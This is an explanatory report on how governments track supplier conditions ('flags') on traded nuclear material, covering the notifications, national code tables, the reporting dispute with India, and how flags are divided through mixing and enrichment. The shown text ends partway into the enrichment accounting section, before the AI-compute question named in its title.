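# Tracking supplier conditions on nuclear material by flag, and whether the method could follow AI chips and compute hours

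## What an obligation on nuclear material is

An obligation is a condition on the use of nuclear material that an importing government accepts from the supplier's government. The two governments write it into a nuclear cooperation agreement, a treaty on peaceful nuclear trade, and it continues to apply as the material moves from one processing plant to another abroad. Australia, Canada and the United States impose the most important obligations in the uranium trade. All three want assurance that their uranium, and anything made from it, is used only for peaceful purposes.

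Governments track these conditions by attaching a code, which the industry calls a flag, to each quantity of material in their accounts. Material that carries at least one obligation is called obligated, and material that carries none is called unobligated. A single quantity can carry several flags. Sellers hold flagged material too. The *Annual Report 2023–24* of the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), which keeps Australia's accounts, lists about 2.6 tonnes of foreign-flagged depleted uranium and a little over a kilogram of plutonium in the country at the end of 2023.

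### From the mine to spent fuel

Uranium passes through several industrial steps before it reaches a power reactor. Mines and mills turn ore into a concentrate, mostly the oxide U3O8. A conversion plant purifies the concentrate and converts it to uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the compound used in enrichment. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises that share to between 3% and 5% for ordinary power reactors. A fabrication plant then makes the enriched uranium into fuel assemblies. After some years, the reactor operator unloads them as spent fuel, which still contains uranium, along with plutonium formed in the reactor. Some countries reprocess spent fuel to recover both.

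These steps rarely happen in one country. *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, a chapter by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) in an annual report from 2001, describes a typical route in which a Japanese utility buys Australian uranium, has it converted in Canada, enriched in France and made into fuel in Japan, and sends the spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. At each border on that route, a government may add a condition or have to ask for consent.

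Enrichment also splits the material. According to the Euratom Supply Agency, which oversees nuclear fuel supply in the EU, enrichers took in 14,139 tonnes of uranium for EU utilities in 2025 and delivered 1,863 tonnes of enriched product. Most of the remainder is depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. It has little value as fuel, but it can carry a flag too.

The accounts therefore sort material into categories. Uranium is depleted below 0.711% uranium-235, natural at 0.711%, low-enriched (LEU) above that but below 20%, and highly enriched (HEU) at 20% or more. Plutonium and thorium have categories of their own. The 20% line matters most for obligations because suppliers generally want a veto over enrichment beyond it.

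Safeguards authorities also divide the accounts by place, into material balance areas. Each is a defined area where an operator can measure everything that comes in, goes out and remains. Over any period, the opening stock plus receipts should equal the closing stock plus shipments and measured discards. In Australia, the OPAL research reactor is one such area and a storage vault is another, while small holdings at universities and government agencies fall under a group of areas for "other locations". Within an area, material of the same category and similar enrichment is interchangeable for accounting purposes, so nobody has to record which drum or cylinder carries which flag.

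### Obligation, origin, ownership and inspection

Uranium has a mining origin and a customs origin, and neither determines which flag it carries, though people outside the industry often mistake the flag for a label of origin. The World Nuclear Association's industry guide *Swaps in the International Nuclear Fuel Market* (2015) explains the two origins using uranium mined in Namibia. Its mining origin is always Namibian. Its customs origin depends on where a plant last transformed it substantially, and customs authorities disagree about what counts. If a French plant converts the uranium, the EU treats it as French, while Canada still treats it as Namibian because it does not regard conversion as a substantial transformation. Once a British plant enriches it, its customs origin becomes British.

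The flag depends on which governments have agreements covering the transfer. Namibia has no nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, so uranium that arrives there directly from Namibia is unobligated, according to *Nuclear Material* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. Even a country that has an agreement can ship uranium outside its terms, and US officials told GAO that Kazakhstan and Russia had done so. Uranium enriched in the United States can also carry a foreign obligation if the enrichment technology is foreign. When GAO reported, the only enrichment plant operating in the country was in New Mexico and belonged to Urenco, a European consortium. Its low-enriched uranium (LEU) carried a foreign obligation because the plant used foreign technology.

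Material can also carry several flags at once. Australian uranium that goes through a US enrichment plant becomes US-obligated too, and its later use has to satisfy both agreements. GAO gives an illustrative example in which material ends up with four flags, for Australia, Canada, Japan and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which makes such agreements for the EU. The Canadian flag in this example comes from conversion with Canadian technology. However, the World Nuclear Association reports that Canada does not apply its export conditions to uranium that foreign customers send there for conversion and then take out again. The United States, by contrast, applies its terms to customers' uranium that is converted, enriched or fabricated there.

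A change of ownership alone does not change uranium's flag. If a utility sells uranium to a trader without moving it, the same conditions still apply, because they come from an undertaking between governments. Two holders can also exchange flags while each keeps its own uranium, as a later section explains.

Obligations are also separate from the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though people confuse the two. IAEA inspectors check whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use and, in most countries, whether it has undeclared material or activities. They generally do not consider whose conditions apply to the material, although DFAT notes a few exceptions under older types of safeguards agreement. The governments concerned and, in the EU, the Euratom authorities enforce obligations; the IAEA does not. Suppliers still rely on the inspections for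 basic assurance, since their agreements require flagged material to be under IAEA safeguards and add bilateral conditions to those safeguards.

Flagged material may not be put to some uses that the IAEA system permits. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the agency inspects only selected facilities, and these states may withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of their agreements. A government that withdrew Australian-flagged uranium for its weapons programme would break its promise to Australia, even if its agreement with the IAEA allowed the withdrawal. For other states, Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a government arrange with the IAEA to use nuclear material in a military activity that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid, such as submarine propulsion. Australia was negotiating such an arrangement in 2024 for its own planned submarines,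 but its customers may not use Australian uranium in this way.

### What the three suppliers demand

The World Nuclear Association's guide has the most convenient summary of the three countries' terms, but it dates from 2015 and is narrower in places than the governments' own descriptions. The table below starts from that summary and adds details from DFAT, GAO and the Canadian regulator.

| Condition | Australia | Canada | United States |
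|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | No nuclear explosives and no other military use, with naval propulsion named | No nuclear explosives; the regulator describes the assurance as one of peaceful use | No nuclear explosives or research on them, and generally no military purpose |
| IAEA safeguards | On all flagged material | On all flagged material | On exported material and on what a reactor makes from it |
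| Transfer to a third country | Prior consent | Prior consent | Prior consent; the third country must accept the same terms |
| Reprocessing | Prior consent | Prior consent, also for storing and using the plutonium | Prior consent |
| Enrichment | Prior consent at 20% or more | Prior consent at 20% or more | Prior consent for enrichment in general |
| Physical protection | Internationally agreed standards | Agreed minimum levels | Adequate measures |

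The first row shows the largest gap between the 2015 summary and other sources. For the United States, the summary mentions only nuclear explosives, but GAO, which read the texts of the agreements a year later, found that they generally rule out any military purpose as well. For Canada, too, the summary mentions only explosive use, whereas *International agreements*, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's list of the country's treaties, describes an assurance that exports serve peaceful purposes. How far the Canadian assurance extends beyond explosives depends on the wording of each agreement, so deciding a borderline case, such as fuel for a naval reactor, requires reading the treaty itself.

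Australia's bar on military use is the most explicit, and a US regulation shows how far it extends. The 2010 agreement between the two countries binds the American government, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to impose its terms on companies. The NRC's *§ 40.56 Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material* (2011) does this by applying Article 8 of the agreement. The rule covers source material, which is essentially thorium and unenriched uranium. Licensees may not receive, process or transfer Australian-obligated source material for military purposes, and the listed purposes include tritium for nuclear explosives, military nuclear propulsion and munitions made with depleted uranium. The list includes these munitions, which involve no nuclear explosion, because the condition covers military use of every kind. The rule does allow a power station to supply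 a military base through the ordinary grid, and a reactor to make medical isotopes for a military hospital.

Suppliers often give consent once, in advance, for a whole programme. By 2001 Australia had done this for reprocessing under five of its agreements, and Canada has similar understandings with Euratom and Japan. For anything outside such a programme, the holder has to ask each time. Recently, for example, ASNO's director general has been approving individual transfers of fuel assemblies containing Australian-flagged uranium for reactors in Ukraine that are under Ukrainian control and away from the fighting. ASNO's figures for 2023 show 166 tonnes of flagged uranium going to Ukrainian reactors, far more than to reactors anywhere else.

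If a customer breaks the terms, Australia can suspend or cancel further deliveries, and its agreements also provide for removing the flagged material. Australia's and Canada's agreements both include fallback safeguards in case IAEA safeguards stop applying.

Three other parts of the 2015 summary need updating. Britain has left Euratom, and the Australia–Euratom agreement has not covered it since the end of 2020. Flagged uranium sent from France to a British enrichment plant now moves between two treaty partners, which used to be an internal transfer. The summary also describes advance US consent to reprocessing and to many retransfers under an agreement with Euratom whose 30-year term ran to April 2026. A later section covers what happens to conditions when an agreement's term ends.

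The third change concerns India. According to the summary, all three suppliers require a country without recognised nuclear-weapon status to put all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. India has never done this, and its safeguards agreement covers only specified material and facilities, according to the IAEA statement in ASNO's report. Yet Canada and the United States both have cooperation agreements with India. World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* reports that the Australian government announced an arrangement in July 2026 to facilitate uranium exports there. An analysis by the Indian defence institute CAPSS (2026) describes the arrangement as monitoring beyond what the IAEA requires. Bilateral conditions matter more in India than in most countries because India has an unsafeguarded military programme alongside its civil one.

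### Why nobody can follow the atoms

No one can tell a supplier where the atoms from its mines end up. Uranium is fungible, meaning that one quantity can replace another of the same specification, and the industry relies on this. In 2015 commercial conversion took place in only five countries and commercial enrichment in seven, so uranium from many mines and owners passes through a few plants. The operators mix customers' batches as production requires, then allocate an equivalent amount of output to each customer on paper. The World Nuclear Association compares this to a bank account, where customers who withdraw money do not get back the same notes and coins they paid in.

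Suppose that a conversion plant receives 100 tonnes of Australian-flagged uranium from one utility and 300 tonnes of unflagged uranium from others, and mixes it thoroughly. The first utility then collects its 100 tonnes. On average, only 25 of those tonnes were mined in Australia, but the Australian flag applies to all 100. The other 75 tonnes mined in Australia go to the other customers, free of any Australian condition. Australia monitors the total amount under its conditions, which is still 100 tonnes. The section on mixing and enrichment explains equivalence and proportionality, the two accounting rules that determine how the flag passes through such a plant.

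The comparison with a bank is limited because uranium comes in grades. A utility that is owed flagged enriched uranium cannot be given the same weight of natural uranium instead. DFAT insists that lower-quality material may not replace higher-quality material.

Another reason to attach the condition to quantities is that suppliers also want control over the plutonium that forms when a reactor burns their uranium, and the original shipment contained no plutonium. A label fixed to the original atoms, if one existed, would need a rule for passing it on to the new element, whereas an account can add an entry for plutonium under the same flag.

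### How much uranium the conditions reach

US reactor operators took delivery of 46.9 million pounds of uranium (measured as U3O8) in 2025, or about 18,000 tonnes of uranium metal. Canada supplied 32% of this, Australia 15% and US mines 7%, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). The combined Canadian and Australian share, 47%, is the same as GAO gave for 2015. EU utilities bought 14,678 tonnes in 2025, with 37% coming from Canada and 9% from Australia, or about 46% combined.

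These figures count uranium by where it was mined, so they are only a rough guide to flags. In the EU, the share under conditions from at least one of the three suppliers is probably higher. A US company, ConverDyn, carried out 21% of the conversion for EU utilities in 2025, and under US policy that work adds an American obligation even to uranium from Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan. Some of the uranium ConverDyn converted will already have been Canadian or Australian, so the two percentages cannot be added. In the United States, uranium from American mines starts without a foreign flag but may acquire one at the enrichment plant. By 2015 most of the LEU in the country was foreign-obligated, although the uranium in it came from many places, some of which had attached no conditions.

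## Agreeing the reports and attaching the flag

Two governments exchange notices to attach a supplier's flag to uranium in the buyer's accounts. They start before shipment, while the supplier can still refuse to send the material, and finish when the buyer's government confirms what arrived. The importing company enters the code its government gives it in its own accounts and does not choose the flag itself.

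### From advance notice to receipt

A nuclear cooperation agreement leaves most of this procedure to an administrative arrangement, a second document that sets out who notifies whom and how both sides account for the material. The UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024) lists eleven agreements. British companies have to supply notifications under four of them, those with Australia, Canada, Euratom and the United States, because these have administrative arrangements. Unlike the agreements, the arrangements are not public.

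To export nuclear material from Britain, a company applies for a licence and states the mass of the material, any flags it already carries and a contact at the end user. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero then decides whether an agreement applies. If one does, the department may ask the receiving government to make the material subject to it. If that government accepts, the conditions take effect when the material arrives. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which keeps Britain's nuclear accounts, sends a shipment notification, and the receiving government answers with a receipt notification. The material then usually goes onto an inventory that both governments have agreed.

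The exporter has to supply the masses of the elements and isotopes, the chemical form, the intended use and the route at least 30 days ahead. It may give estimates and correct them later. For material under the agreement with Australia, it has to send the final figures within five days of shipment. If no agreement covers an export, the department may ask the other government for a separate assurance.

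Imports into the United States follow much the same sequence. Hembree's *Obligations Accounting*, a set of training slides for companies that report to the US database, describes two rounds of messages. In the first, the foreign government sends a prior notification, seeking assurance that the material will come under the agreement on arrival and that the recipient has authority to hold it and will protect it physically. In the second, a confirmation follows. The US government acknowledges each message in turn. If the uranium already carries a third country's flag and is moving on from its first buyer, that country also gets a confirmation.

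The first round therefore settles whether the conditions apply, and the second gives both governments a record of the same transfer. A supplier that skipped the first round would be trying to impose conditions on uranium already abroad.

### Who files what

The US database is the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, manages it and shares the cost with the NRC. When GAO audited the system in 2016, about 420 companies and government bodies sent it data. It processed around a million transaction records a year and cost about $4 million a year to run. It covered 17 materials but recorded flags on only six: depleted, natural and enriched uranium, plutonium, thorium and uranium-233.

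A foreign government sends its notice to the State Department and NNSA, and the NRC or the Department of Energy informs the facility. A company importing material learns the flag from an NRC notice, according to *Foreign Obligations* (Martyn, 2013). A company exporting material needs a licence that authorises the codes and quantities it sends out.

The company then files Form 741, the transaction report used as the basis for all US reporting to foreign governments. The NRC's 2020 *Instructions for Completing Nuclear Material Transaction Reports* require the shipper to file by the end of the next working day and the receiver to file within ten days of receipt. Companies must report movements of at least one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or the uranium-235 in enriched uranium, and at least one kilogram of foreign-flagged natural or depleted uranium or thorium. The NRC estimates that each form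 takes an hour and a quarter to complete.

Five boxes on the form hold the flag. The company enters a line number, the code of the country or countries concerned, the type of material and the weight of the flagged element. For enriched uranium, it also enters the weight of the flagged isotope. The flagged weight of any material may not exceed the total weight of that material listed elsewhere on the form.

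For a domestic transfer, the shipper and receiver each file a report, so the two can be compared. There is no government notice, and the shipper assigns the flags from its own balance and the receiver enters the same ones. This comparison is weaker for imports and exports. A foreign shipper does not file with NMMSS, so the US importer completes both halves of the form. For an export, NMMSS generates the foreign receiver's half from the shipper's figures. *Obligations Accounting*, a 2013 set of slides by Hembree and Myers, explains that the independent evidence is the foreign government's notification, which NMMSS staff pair with the company's transaction. Importers also have to use the foreign shipper's batch names so that the IAEA can match the two countries' reports.

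In the EU, the European Commission assigns the codes. Article 19 of *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires operators to mark flagged material in their accounting records, inventory change reports, material balance reports and physical inventory lists. They also mark it in advance notices of imports and exports, and operators in a country joining the EU mark it in their first inventory. The inventory change report is due within 15 days of the end of each month, even if nothing has changed. Unless an agreement specifically forbids it, operators may physically mix flagged and unflagged material and then allocate the codes in proportion.

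In the EU, an operator must give advance notice when more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material moves, either in one consignment or in several to or from the same state within twelve months. Effective kilograms reflect the material's weapons value as well as its weight. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, they equal the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. At 4% enrichment the multiplier is 0.04², or 0.0016, so 625 kilograms of uranium make one effective kilogram. At 90% enrichment, about 1.2 kilograms are enough. The multiplier for natural uranium is 0.0001, so it takes ten tonnes, and one kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Consignments too small to require notice still appear in the monthly report with their codes.

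For an export above the threshold, the operator's notice must reach the Commission at least eight working days before packing. If a supplier's consent is needed, the operator may not ship the material until the Commission confirms that the supplier has consented. An import notice is due by the day of receipt and at least five working days before unpacking.

British operators put flags in much the same reports but send them to ONR, which publishes its codes and sends each partner an annual summary. Before flagged material arrives, the energy department writes to the importing company with the conditions and asks it to declare the intended use.

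Canada attaches the flag through the import licence. Under the CNSC's *REGDOC-2.13.1, Safeguards and Nuclear Material Accountancy*, the regulator tells the importer, when it issues the licence, whether the material will carry a foreign flag. The company then records flags in an inventory change document each time its stock changes, and keeps an annual summary of opening and closing balances by country. For a transfer inside Canada, the shipper tells the receiver which flags come with the material, and the receiver takes over the duty to track them. The transfer rule comes from the CNSC's *Guidance for Accounting and Reporting of Nuclear Material*, a 2010 document that the regulator has since replaced.

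### The codes

The British list is short enough to print in full.

| UK code | Material it covers |
|---|---|
| A | Subject to the agreement with the United States |
| C | Subject to the agreement with Canada |
| D | Canadian material enriched in the United States, subject to both agreements |
| S | Subject to the agreement with Australia |
| T | Australian material enriched in the United States, subject to both agreements |
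| P | Other material supplied under a peaceful-use clause |
| N | None of the above, but still under British safeguards |

The letters D and T each stand for two flags. A holder of material under D must meet both Canada's and the United States' conditions. The list has no letter for Japan, China or India, although Britain has agreements with all three. Any conditions those countries attach to the material have to go under P or into the export licence application, where the holder should name any other agreement it knows of.

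The United States uses numbers and needs many more of them. The table below gives a selection from the NRC's list as of December 2018. The "LES" in "LES centrifuge" is Louisiana Energy Services, the Urenco subsidiary that owns the enrichment plant in New Mexico.

| US code | Flags it stands for |
|---|---|
| 31 | Australia |
| 32 | Canada |
| 33 | Euratom |
| 34 | Japan |
| 41 | India |
| 87 | Australia and Canada |
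| 88 | Australia, Canada and Euratom |
| 90 | LES centrifuge enrichment |
| 94 | LES centrifuge enrichment and Canada |
| 98 | Australia, Canada and LES centrifuge enrichment |
| 77 | Australia, Canada, Euratom, Japan and LES centrifuge enrichment |
| WR | Uranium from former Soviet weapons |

This list has no American code because US accounts track what the country owes to others. The Canadian forms likewise leave the flag field blank for Canadian material. A quantity of uranium therefore changes code when it crosses a border, even if its conditions have not changed. Canadian uranium that goes through the New Mexico plant has code 94 in the US accounts, which stands for Canada and the centrifuges. If it then goes to Britain, it fits code D, which stands for Canada and the United States. Someone has to translate between the codes, using information from the notices that governments send each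 other.

The number of combined codes also grows quickly, since five flags that can occur in any mixture give 31 possible combinations. For Australia, Canada, Euratom, Japan and LES centrifuge enrichment, the NRC's list has codes for 25 of the 31, and companies with any other combination have to contact NMMSS staff. From 1979, an earlier US system gave foreign material an eight-character number made up of four two-character fields for countries or organisations. According to Hembree and Myers, this failed when a government attached conditions at a stage that had no field, such as conversion, fabrication or storage, or when the condition came from equipment. On 1 October 2003 NMMSS replaced this number with the present codes, and the government told each facility which flagged balances to start from.

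Code tables can contain mistakes. Both sets of training slides give 87 as Australia and Japan, a combination that already has code 81. The NRC's instructions and its older one-page table, *Foreign Obligation Codes*, both give 87 as Australia and Canada. A company that relied on the slides would read a Canadian flag as a Japanese one.

### One quantity with several flags

GAO's example of uranium with four flags shows how flags stack. Uranium mined and milled in Australia gets an Australian flag when it is shipped to Canada. A plant there converts it using Canadian technology, and it gets a Canadian flag as well when it leaves for Europe. Enrichment with European technology adds a Euratom flag before the uranium goes to Japan. A fabricator there uses Japanese technology to make it into fuel, which gets a Japanese flag when it is exported to a US reactor. The reactor operator then holds fuel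 under conditions from four partners, three of which supplied technology rather than uranium.

GAO did not check the agreements those four partners have with one another. The NRC's 2018 list has no code for exactly this combination. It has one for Australia, Canada and Euratom, one for Australia, Euratom and Japan, and one for Canada, Euratom and Japan. The only code with all four partners also includes LES centrifuge enrichment, which this uranium has not been through.

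Accounts have to distinguish material that carries several flags at once from material divided between flags. The CNSC's 2010 guidance gives the clearest rule. If half of a 100-kilogram shipment is obligated to country X and half to country Y, the company reports 50 kilograms for each. If the whole shipment is obligated to both, it reports 100 kilograms for each, and the flags correctly add up to 200 kilograms on 100 kilograms of uranium. The US method avoids this double count on the form by using a single code for each combination of flags, but it requires the long list of codes.

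The same caution applies to national totals. Hembree and Myers put the enriched uranium in the United States at the end of 2012 at 16,070 tonnes under Canadian flags, 11,395 under Euratom's, 5,399 under Australian and 1,918 under Japanese. Adding these to get 34,782 tonnes would overstate the physical stock if each partner's total includes material it shares with other partners, as in the Canadian method.

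### When processing adds a flag

Uranium sent abroad only for processing can gain a flag in two ways. The plant's country can attach its own conditions when the material leaves, or the plant can use foreign equipment or technology that was supplied with conditions on whatever it produces. British guidance warns companies that agreements differ on how far conditions extend to processed material, so a company has to ask about each agreement.

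Toll processing is the conversion or enrichment of a customer's uranium for a fee. British accounts need codes D and T because of the American flag on such uranium.

The World Nuclear Association's 2015 guide describes a Canadian exemption for toll conversion, but the exemption does not appear in the CNSC's rules on foreign flags. Under those rules, the regulator will assign a Canadian flag to any unobligated material leaving the country for nuclear use, with no exception for customers' uranium. Either the exemption rests on a practice outside this document, or its scope has changed since 2015. An owner who wants unflagged uranium back from a Canadian converter should confirm with the regulator before shipping that the exemption applies, because a Canadian flag would affect every later use of the material.

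The foreign flag on uranium from the New Mexico plant comes from the Washington Agreement, an international treaty. The treaty requires the United States to track and report what the plant produces with European centrifuges, and to keep the technology and the product in peaceful use. Even uranium from a mine in Wyoming leaves the plant under code 90. The NRC normally makes the facility responsible for adding such a flag and reporting it to NMMSS, and the two typically settle the timing by correspondence. Reports to Japan are organised by equipment rather than by type of material, unlike those to the other partners.

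Flags from different agreements can also end at different points. The flag on uranium from former Soviet weapons ends when a reactor begins to irradiate the fuel, and companies may not exchange that flag for another. Conditions from the ordinary cooperation agreements continue after irradiation begins.

### How uranium enters with no flag

Material enters unflagged if the two governments have no agreement, or if they have one but do not use it for that shipment. When GAO reported, uranium from Uzbekistan and Namibia entered the United States unflagged because there was no agreement with either country, and some Kazakh and Russian uranium had entered unflagged because the existing agreements were not used. A consignment can also be partly flagged. The US government's notification must then specify the flagged quantity, and the company reports only that amount.

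Canada states explicitly that material counts as unobligated while it is in the country if the CNSC has sent no notification. The rule gives companies certainty, but it also means that the field is blank both when a notice is lost and when no conditions apply. Hembree and Myers list a missing flag first among the common reporting problems in the United States, followed by the wrong country, the wrong material type and the wrong quantity. Pairing foreign notices with transactions can catch a flag that the company left out, but only if a government sent a notice for it.

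In the British system, operators mark material that has no supplier conditions with the letter N instead of leaving the field empty. This takes almost no effort, and it means an empty field stands out as an error.

A blank flag field matters most where a government has a military programme. NNSA's *Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) Users Guide* (2022) bars foreign-flagged material from transfers to the Defense Department under the section of the law that covers weapons and other military uses. An official applying this rule can rely only on the flag in the account.

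### How much the buyer must report: the dispute over India

Several agreements have stalled over how much the buyer must report under each supplier's flag, though governments seldom argue over whether the buyer should promise peaceful use. The United States also reports more to some partners than to others. In 2013 it sent monthly and annual reports to Australia, Canada, Euratom and Japan, but only annual ones to several smaller partners. The annual reports to Australia, Canada and Euratom give totals for the whole country and do not name facilities. The partners use them to reconcile their own records.

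India resisted this kind of reporting. Its negotiators argued that IAEA inspections already covered imported uranium, and that separate accounts for each supplier would duplicate those inspections and intrude on India's programme. Suppliers answered that the IAEA does not divide its figures by flag. An inspector can confirm that all the uranium in a safeguarded reactor is present without knowing how much of it is Canadian, or how much of the plutonium in the spent fuel cannot be reprocessed unless Canada consents.

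Canada faced this problem first. It signed a cooperation agreement with India in 2010, but the two governments did not settle the arrangement for implementing it until late 2012, and the agreement entered into force in 2013. Canada had wanted to account for its material in India as it does elsewhere. The arrangement created a joint committee and an exchange of information, which the Canadian government said met its non-proliferation requirements. Critics suspected that Canada had accepted less reporting than usual, but because the arrangement is unpublished, neither side could prove its case in public.

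The United States, which had signed its agreement in 2008, also sought information that would let it follow material under its flag. In January 2015 President Obama and Prime Minister Modi announced that they had resolved the remaining obstacles. According to press reports at the time, Washington had dropped its demand for separate tracking and would rely largely on IAEA safeguards. That arrangement is unpublished too. The United States is set up to report to India in turn, since its accounts include a code, 41, for material on which India has imposed conditions.

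Australia's case produced the fullest public argument. After Australia and India signed their agreement in September 2014, John Carlson, who had headed ASNO until 2010, objected that it departed from Australia's long-standing terms. He warned that Australia might be unable to keep track of its uranium in India if India did not supply accounts by flag. Without those accounts, he argued, Australia could not establish that India was meeting the other conditions. He also criticised the agreement's treatment of reprocessing and the weakness of Australia's remedies. His objection carries particular weight because he had run Australia's system, but he was judging an agreement whose detailed reporting rules were not public.

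Officials replied that the administrative arrangement would let Australia account for its material. In a September 2015 report, the Australian parliament's treaties committee supported ratification but recommended that sales wait until India had fully separated its civil and military facilities, with IAEA verification, and had set up an independent nuclear regulator. The government ratified the agreement that November and declined to make sales wait for those steps. In 2016 parliament passed a law to protect approvals of civil nuclear exports to India from being challenged as breaches of Australia's safeguards commitments.

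The committee's conditions dealt more with the structure of India's programme than with the accounting for nuclear material. Even if India completely separated its civil and military plants, Australia would still need a report by flag to know how much flagged plutonium India held on the civil side. If that report followed the pattern of the US reports, it could give a national total for each category of material without naming any facility. India's objection to intrusion is strong against a demand for plant-by-plant data but much weaker against a request for such totals. Outsiders cannot tell whether each supplier asked for plant-by-plant data or national totals.

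Trade with India has gone ahead while questions about its reporting remain open. The Canadian producer Cameco agreed in 2015 to supply India for five years, and in March 2026 it signed another contract, for deliveries from 2027 to 2035. Australia's arrangement with India came in July 2026, more than ten years after the two governments signed their agreement. The extra monitoring that CAPSS describes would be a real concession by India if it includes accounts by flag. It remains unsettled whether India will send Australia an annual balance, whether that balance will include plutonium, and whether ASNO can query the figures. The same three questions have been open for Canada since 2013 and for the United States since 2015.

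## Carrying the flag through mixing, enrichment and irradiation

Once a flagged consignment enters a plant, it soon stops matching the batch described in the import notice. A converter mixes it with other customers' uranium. An enricher splits it into product and tails, the depleted uranium left over, and a reactor turns some of it into plutonium. Operators use two rules, equivalence and proportionality, to work out how much of each output carries the flag.

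### Equivalence and proportionality

Under the equivalence principle, when flagged material loses its separate identity, for instance in a mixing tank, an equal quantity of equal quality carries the flag instead. UK government guidance extends this to material that is only deemed to have lost its identity, so an operator can use the rule without physically mixing anything. The European Commission's 2025 regulation has a broader definition, under which an obligation on one quantity may pass to another if the two meet criteria for quantity, category, isotopic composition, physical and chemical form, and state, such as fresh or irradiated.

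Under the proportionality principle, if an operator mixes flagged material with other material and processes or irradiates them together, the flag applies to the same proportion of the output as of the input. In the Euratom definition, the output includes by-products, waste and losses as well as the product.

In the earlier conversion plant example, proportionality means that a quarter of the output is flagged, or 100 of the 400 tonnes if nothing is lost. Equivalence lets the operator assign all 100 tonnes to the utility that delivered flagged uranium, instead of marking every customer's cylinders as one-quarter Australian.

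British guidance also requires the physical balance for a process or area to equal the sum of the amounts recorded under all the obligation codes there, including the code for unflagged material. This works because each kilogram appears under only one British code. The Canadian method counts material once for every flag it carries, so the check needs an extra step there.

### Equal quality

The rule against shifting a flag onto worse material has been worded in more than one way. Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality*, part of a Senate committee report, quotes a submission from Australia's safeguards office that ruled out substituting material of a different category, such as natural or depleted uranium for enriched uranium. In 2001 DFAT gave the same example but ruled out only material of lower quality. Moving a flag from natural to enriched uranium would therefore break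 the first version but not the second, because it changes the category without lowering the quality. The Euratom criteria include category, so such a move might not be acceptable in the EU.

Under the British guidance, quality depends on isotopic composition and on state or form, including whether the material has been irradiated in a reactor. A utility therefore cannot move a flag from a tonne of fresh fuel to a tonne of uranium in spent fuel, even if both fall in the low-enriched category. The governments party to an agreement can allow a reduction in quality and can agree their own standards of equivalence.

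Ordinary industrial work often lowers the quality of flagged uranium, and the British rules permit this. Enrichment leaves flagged tails, but the guidance allows it because the process maintains the overall quality of the input. Holders may also blend or irradiate natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium in the normal course of business. The guidance does not give this permission for highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The Australian submission adds a general rule that equivalence may not be used to get around safeguards that ensure peaceful use.

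### The unit for dividing a flag

The British rule calculates proportions by the mass of the element for natural and depleted uranium, thorium and plutonium, and by the mass of the fissile isotopes, uranium-235 or uranium-233, for enriched uranium. US reports include the figures needed to divide material the same way. Hembree's training slides list kilograms of the element for natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, grams of the element for plutonium, and grams of both uranium and uranium-235 for enriched uranium.

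The choice matters when an operator blends two batches of different enrichment. It makes no difference if everything entering a process has the same enrichment, because 40% of the uranium then contains 40% of the uranium-235.

### Enrichment

An enrichment plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so two balances must hold. If F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and xf, xp and xt are their shares of uranium-235, then:

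F = P + T

F·xf = P·xp + T·xt

Replacing T with F − P in the second equation gives the mass of product:

P = F(xf − xt)/(xp − xt)

Suppose a plant takes in 10,000 kg of natural uranium at 0.711%, of which 40% carries the Australian flag. It produces uranium enriched to 4.5% and leaves tails at 0.25%. The product comes to 10,000 × 0.461/4.25, or about 1,085 kg, leaving 8,915 kg of tails. Under the proportionality principle, 40% of each carries the Australian flag.

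| | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) | Flagged uranium (kg) | Flagged uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed, 0.711% | 10,000 | 71.1 | 4,000 | 28.4 |
| Product, 4.5% | 1,085 | 48.8 | 434 | 19.5 |
| Tails, 0.25% | 8,915 | 22.3 | 3,566 | 8.9 |

The flagged product and tails together weigh 4,000 kg and contain 28.4 kg of uranium-235, the same as the flagged feed. Without proportionality, an operator could put the flag on 4,000 kg of tails and leave the whole product free of conditions. The flagged weight would still be correct, but only 10 kg of uranium-235 would remain under the Australian flag, and none of it would be in reactor fuel.

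The result also depends on the tails assay, the share of uranium-235 left in the tails. If the operator lowers it to 0.20%, the same feed yields about 1,188 kg of product, and the flagged part rises from 434 kg to 475 kg. A supplier checking its partner's figures therefore needs the tails assay as well as the weight of feed. The Australian submission allowed operators to derive the flagged quantities by calculation or from a plant's operating parameters. British guidance asks for allocations based on safeguards data, which suggests using the operator's reported measurements rather than the tails assay in a customer's contract.

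Conditions that a plant adds apply in addition to those divided this way. If the plant in the example were the one in New Mexico, its centrifuge flag would apply to all 1,085 kg of product. The 434 kg would carry US code 93, for Australia and the centrifuges, and the remaining 651 kg would carry code 90, for the centrifuges alone.

Nuclear material accounts record enrichment as a change of category. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 15 December 2005 on guidelines for the application* (2005) includes sample entries for the previous Euratom regulation, whose reporting forms remain in use until October 2028. One entry for an enrichment plant moves 1,480,118 grams of uranium from the natural category to the low-enriched category. This uranium contains 73,533 grams of uranium-235, or about 5%. Another entry moves 8,383,640 grams to the depleted category, containing about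 0.23% uranium-235. The operator files one line for each change, and the Commission's database generates the matching deduction from natural uranium.

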